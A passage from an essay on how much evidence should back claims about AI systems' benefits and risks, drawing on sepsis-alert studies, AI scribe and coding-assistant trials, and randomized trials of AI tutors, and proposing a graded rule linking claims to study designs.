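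A statistically nonsignificant result does not mean the benefit is zero. The randomized trials have a lower central estimate than the other studies, but the managers might reasonably put the chance that randomization avoided serious bias at 90 percent. The expected net benefit would then be 20.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 − 5, or about 6.3 deaths prevented, which is more than the nonrandomized studies support. But this result depends on accepting the central estimate. If the alerts work only by speeding up antibiotics, the five minutes they saved in those trials would prevent about one death per 1,000, too few to offset the 5 subtracted in this example even if the managers are certain of the effect.

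### From 1,000 patients to a country

At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop sepsis each year. Multiplying this by 28.5 lives saved per 1,000 gives about 48,000 lives saved annually. A company could advertise that number and defend both figures behind it, since the ratio comes from a published review and the case count from the CDC.

Alerts might save fewer than 23,000 lives, even though the 95 percent interval for the total runs from 23,000 to 74,000. Every hospital's share of the total depends on the same ratio of 0.81, so if bias produced part of that ratio, the errors all go in the same direction and do not cancel out. Multiplying the trials' interval by the same number of patients gives a range from 92,000 fewer deaths to 38,000 more.

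The multiplication also assumes that none of these patients are already covered by alerts. A physician who rated the review by Ein Alshaeba and colleagues for other clinicians noted that such systems are widely used. Suppose half of the country's patients with sepsis are in hospitals that have them. Under the managers' original assumptions, new alerts for the other half would prevent about 7,300 deaths a year before accounting for harms and costs, and about 3,000 after accounting for them. That would still be an important benefit, but it is a sixteenth of the number in the brochure.

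### Expected and realized gains outside hospitals

The hardest number to estimate is q, the chance that a benefit carries over to ordinary use. Other kinds of AI provide some evidence. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews studies of AI for programming, medical notes and clinical decisions, and concludes that gains usually fall short of what sellers and users expect.

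One example is the AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the notes. Microsoft publicized an average saving of five minutes per visit with its DAX Copilot. In a randomized trial of 238 physicians at UCLA, DAX changed the time spent on notes by −1.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval, −9.4 to +5.9). A competing product, Nabla, reduced it by 9.5 percent. Microsoft's figure may cover more than note-writing, so it is not quite the same measure as the trial's. But in another study, physicians using DAX spent 4.5 minutes per patient on documentation, down from 5.3, so saving five minutes would have required eliminating nearly all of their documentation time.

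Much of the shortfall in the UCLA trial arose because physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla saved time only in those visits, it saved roughly 30 percent in each. A hospital that applied the 30 percent from a demonstration to every visit would expect three times the benefit it got.

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. In a study of 252 physicians, 86.5 percent thought a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but their impressions had no overall association with the measured change. For the same reason, hospitals should be careful with testimonials about sepsis alerts.

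Not all of Lobentanzer's examples support the general conclusion that AI's benefits fall short of what is claimed. IBM publicized agreement of up to 96 percent between its Watson for Oncology and a panel of cancer doctors on lung cancer, and a Korean study later found 48.9 percent agreement on colon cancer. The gap therefore reflects both overstatement and the difference in disease. In a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, participants finished a standard task 56 percent faster but estimated their gain at only 35 percent. The review also covers a selection of well-known products, so it cannot show how often benefits fall short across AI.

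The best-known result in the review comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. They took 19 percent longer with it, but afterward still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

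That result went out of date quickly. METR (2026) reported a second experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and 47 new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that nobody submits, so the experiment probably missed the work on which AI helped most. Some programmers also did not finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, which weakens the comparison even for the tasks they submitted.

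*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers' productivity rose more than the firms' output did. With AI agents, the delay moved to code review, where colleagues took longer and sent more changes back. Hospitals can have the same problem when a model flags more patients than the nurses can see.

### Four trials of AI tutors

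Randomized trials of AI tutors show most clearly how much a benefit can vary between settings. The table reports effects in standard deviations (SD) of test scores or grades. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile of the class to about the 60th.

| Setting | How students got the AI | Effect of being offered it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone | Teachers led lessons with it | +0.26 SD |
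| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | One click away during remedial math practice | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| 30 instructors at the University of Maryland | Optional, on the course website | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |
| 55 classes at 19 universities | Instructors designed their own tools | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |

The first trial tested a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini over eight weeks. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), 69 percent of students used it for the intended 12 hours or more. Teachers in the comparison classrooms received the same training, and an outside organization designed and ran the tests, which makes the trial's design stronger than that of most sepsis-alert studies. However, the estimated effect is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Based on the enrollment of 1,763 students listed in the AEA RCT Registry,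 about 7 percent were missing at the final test.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee of Khan Academy's math exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The gains were similar to other studies' estimates for the exercises alone. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The trial therefore supports the claim that the program as a whole is beneficial, but offers little evidence that the AI tutor added anything.

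This was probably not because AI systems cannot teach. *StudentBench* (2026) assigned participants to an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. Those participants had a session to attend, while the Tennessee students had a button they could ignore, much as a nurse can ignore an icon in a patient list.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reported harm from an AI tutor at Maryland. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, then reported gains on supervised exams, which they attributed to the freedom they had given instructors. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the trial did not compare instructor-designed tools with standard ones. Maryland's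 instructors also had some freedom, since they could choose the course materials and the tutor's mode. The two trials also differed in subjects, technical support and outcome measures.

A school district that had seen only the Sierra Leone result would probably have overestimated a tutor's benefit in Tennessee by a factor of three or four. The benefit also varied widely within Sierra Leone. The researchers estimated that students who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who started one SD below average gained about 0.06 SD.

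### The case for strict standards

People who want strong evidence before a launch argue that launches are hard to reverse. This is more plausible when a model fails to deliver a benefit than when it sends too many alerts, because nurses notice too many alerts much more easily. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts within weeks when nurses complained, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1 of Epic's model four years after the Michigan test.

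A comparison group may be even harder to recover. METR could compare work with and without AI in early 2025, but a year later it had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI. Once doctors and nurses rely on an alert, they may likewise refuse to have it switched off for a trial, whether or not it works. This is a good reason to measure the benefit during the launch, but it does not require delaying the launch.

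Another argument is that sellers choose which studies to run and which numbers to repeat. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the Tennessee trial, but its founder still chose which result to emphasize. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan wrote of the 0.14 SD estimate, "That's the number I want to anchor on." This is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. It is legitimate for students who stay in the program, but a district deciding whether to offer the program needs the effect on everyone assigned to it, which was about half as large.

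Google's documents differ in a similar way. The technical report gives the confidence interval and says that stronger students gained most and that new tools often widen gaps between students. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* describes a "positive profound effect". Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* puts the gain at 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Applying the same conversion to the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of about two months to about three years.

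Excluding sellers' studies would be a mistake, however, because sellers pay for many of the good ones. Google registered its analysis plan before the trial, and an outside organization measured the results. Buyers can insist on both protections, whoever pays for the study. Selective publication is not limited to companies, either. In *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a statistical test suggested that small studies with disappointing results for antibiotics and lactate tests might be missing, though it showed no sign of this for deaths.

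The last argument, that weak benefits take money from better uses, depends on the price. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Tennessee program at about $15 per student a year, against several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, which raises scores by about 0.3 SD. If tutoring costs $3,000, the program delivers more than 40 times as much learning per dollar, although each student learns far less. A program with a small benefit can therefore be good value. But if the exercises alone would have produced the same gain, any money spent on the AI tutor was wasted. The argument is stronger for hospital programs like Kaiser's, which need dedicated nurses around the clock.

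### The case for lighter standards

The most serious argument for lighter standards is that delay leads to avoidable deaths. If alerts prevent 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis, a two-year delay leads to 57 more deaths at a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year. If alerts do as much harm as the unfavorable end of the trials' interval, the same delay prevents about 45 deaths. Under the managers' assumptions, the expected result of waiting is about seven additional deaths. Those deaths matter, but they are far fewer than the 57 implied by the published ratio.

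Hospitals can avoid most of the harm from delay by randomizing the order in which sites get a system. Large hospital groups rarely launch a system everywhere at once, and Kaiser took almost two and a half years to reach 19 hospitals. If it had chosen randomly among the hospitals that were ready at each stage, patients would have waited no longer on average, and the result would have been much easier to trust. Li and colleagues used a similar approach when they randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would start a term later. Although the harm from delay is a good argument against requiring a finished trial before any launch, it is a poor argument against randomizing the launch.

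Supporters of lighter standards also point out that AI models change faster than researchers can test them. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. The researchers let the classrooms use the new version, as ordinary schools would, and argued that short, realistic trials are more useful to schools that have to decide now. METR's results suggest that an estimate can be out of date within a year.

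This argument is weaker for hospital alerts. Hundreds of hospitals were using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model three years after its release, which is more than enough time for a trial. Problems outside the model also often prevent a benefit. A better tutor would not have helped the students in Tennessee who never wrote to it, and a better sepsis score does not fix a shortage of nurses on a ward.

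Researchers can test updates faster when the model itself is what matters. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models to use. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A hospital could compare two versions of an alert similarly. But METR's pilot had no group working without AI, so it measured only the benefit of the upgrade. A series of such comparisons could show that each version improves on the last without showing that the first was useful.

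Finally, some people argue that low-risk tools should be deployed and then evaluated in use, but it is hard to know in advance which tools are low-risk. Few people would have considered a study assistant or a pop-up about a kidney test dangerous, yet results from trials of both suggested harm. Still, Maryland's experience supports testing in use. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. The researchers tested it in real courses and saw a possible problem by comparing instructors who had it with the half who did not.

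In Arizona, 6,000 students used an AI math tutor called Goblins, but there was no randomized comparison group. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. Barshay points out that the more frequent users may simply have been more motivated. The TREWS study has the same weakness. Even widespread use of a system does not, by itself, show whether the system caused the better results.

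### A graded rule

These arguments support requiring more evidence for stronger claims. A hospital or company that says only that its model is accurate should need less evidence than one that says its model saves lives. The following rule sets the minimum study design for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Minimum design | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The model identifies patients at risk in this hospital | A silent test on local patients, counting only scores from before clinicians acted | A limited launch with a comparison group |
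| Staff act sooner because of the alerts | Repeated measurements before and after launch, with no other major change at the time | Keeping a cheap tool while collecting data on outcomes |
| Patients here do better with the program | A comparison group without it over the same period, which neither staff nor patients choose, and a count of all deaths | Paying for the program long term |
| Patients elsewhere will do better | Randomized trials, or designs nearly as strong, in at least two different settings | Wide adoption, and estimates of lives saved nationally |
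| The benefit outweighs a serious risk | The evidence for the previous claim, plus an estimate of the harm in comparable units | Accepting the risk |

The rule restricts claims about benefit but still lets hospitals try systems whose benefit is unproven. A hospital with good results from a silent test can launch cheap alerts immediately if it says that their benefit is unknown and sets up a comparison to measure it. How confident the hospital needs to be depends on the break-even point, so an alert that only changes a color on a screen can go ahead on much weaker evidence than a program that needs 20 nurses. Current US law does not require the third kind of evidence.

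The requirement for two settings is the most demanding part. The tutor trials are the best reason for it, because capable researchers tested broadly similar technology and got results from −0.37 to +0.32 SD. Two trials will not cover every hospital, but a second one in a different kind of hospital would at least show whether the first success was limited to its setting.

Most small companies and hospitals could not afford to run such a trial alone, but a dozen hospitals that already plan to install the same software can draw lots for the order in which they install it and share their data. Smaller developers could also make the weaker claims until they have better evidence. They would lose some sales, but their products could still reach patients.

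Another objection is that ranking studies by design can favor a study for its type rather than its quality. A trial can randomize thousands of patients and still leave out the deaths that matter most, as CONCERN did, and a careful nonrandomized study like Kaiser's may deserve more trust than a small or badly run trial. The table therefore gives minimum standards, and a claim that meets them may still be false. It should also allow exceptions for weaker designs when deaths fall so much and so suddenly that nothing but the model could plausibly explain it.

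### Whether risks should face the same standard

Some people would hold risks to a lower standard of proof, so that a plausible harm counts against a system before anyone has demonstrated it. This is reasonable because the patients who bear the harm usually did not choose the system, and because rare harms are so hard to detect that most would never count if they had to be proved first. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than one false alarm in 1,200 leads to a death, a hospital would need about 3,600 false alarms without a single such death, and it would have to recognize such deaths when they occurred.

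But a rule that counts every conceivable harm and only proven benefits is also biased. A death from unnoticed sepsis matters as much as a death from an unnecessary antibiotic. It is better to estimate the size and probability of both benefits and harms, and never to treat an effect as zero just because a result missed statistical significance. Evidence of the same quality should change the estimate by the same amount, whether it supports a benefit or a harm.

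The Maryland trial is a useful test because opponents of AI in schools have as much reason to repeat its result as Khan Academy has to repeat 0.14. Across all courses, grades fell by an estimated 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5 percent level. The October 2026 abstract of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* gives only the figure of 0.37 from sections of the same course, which is arguably the fairer comparison but also the larger estimate.

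Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, raised the more basic problem that only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40 percent of those used it just once. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to produce the overall drop of 0.37 (0.37/0.15), which is hard to believe. The tutor could have lowered grades in some other way, such as by leading instructors to change how they ran their courses, but chance differences among 30 instructors could also explain much of the result. A claim of an equally large benefit would deserve the same doubt if so few people had used the system.

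The same measurement can be evidence of both a benefit and a risk. METR studies programmers' productivity partly because faster programming could speed up AI research. A company may present a 1.8-fold speed-up as a benefit to its customers, while people who fear that AI is advancing too quickly see it as a danger. If the experiment is too small and artificial to support one of these claims, it can't support the other either.

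It can still be reasonable to ask the two sides for different kinds of evidence. Researchers cannot ethically run a trial to find out whether a system causes a disaster, so people assessing that risk have to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests, near misses and expert judgment. Companies that claim everyday benefits, such as fewer deaths or better grades, can usually run a trial by introducing the system in randomly chosen wards or classrooms a few months before the others.
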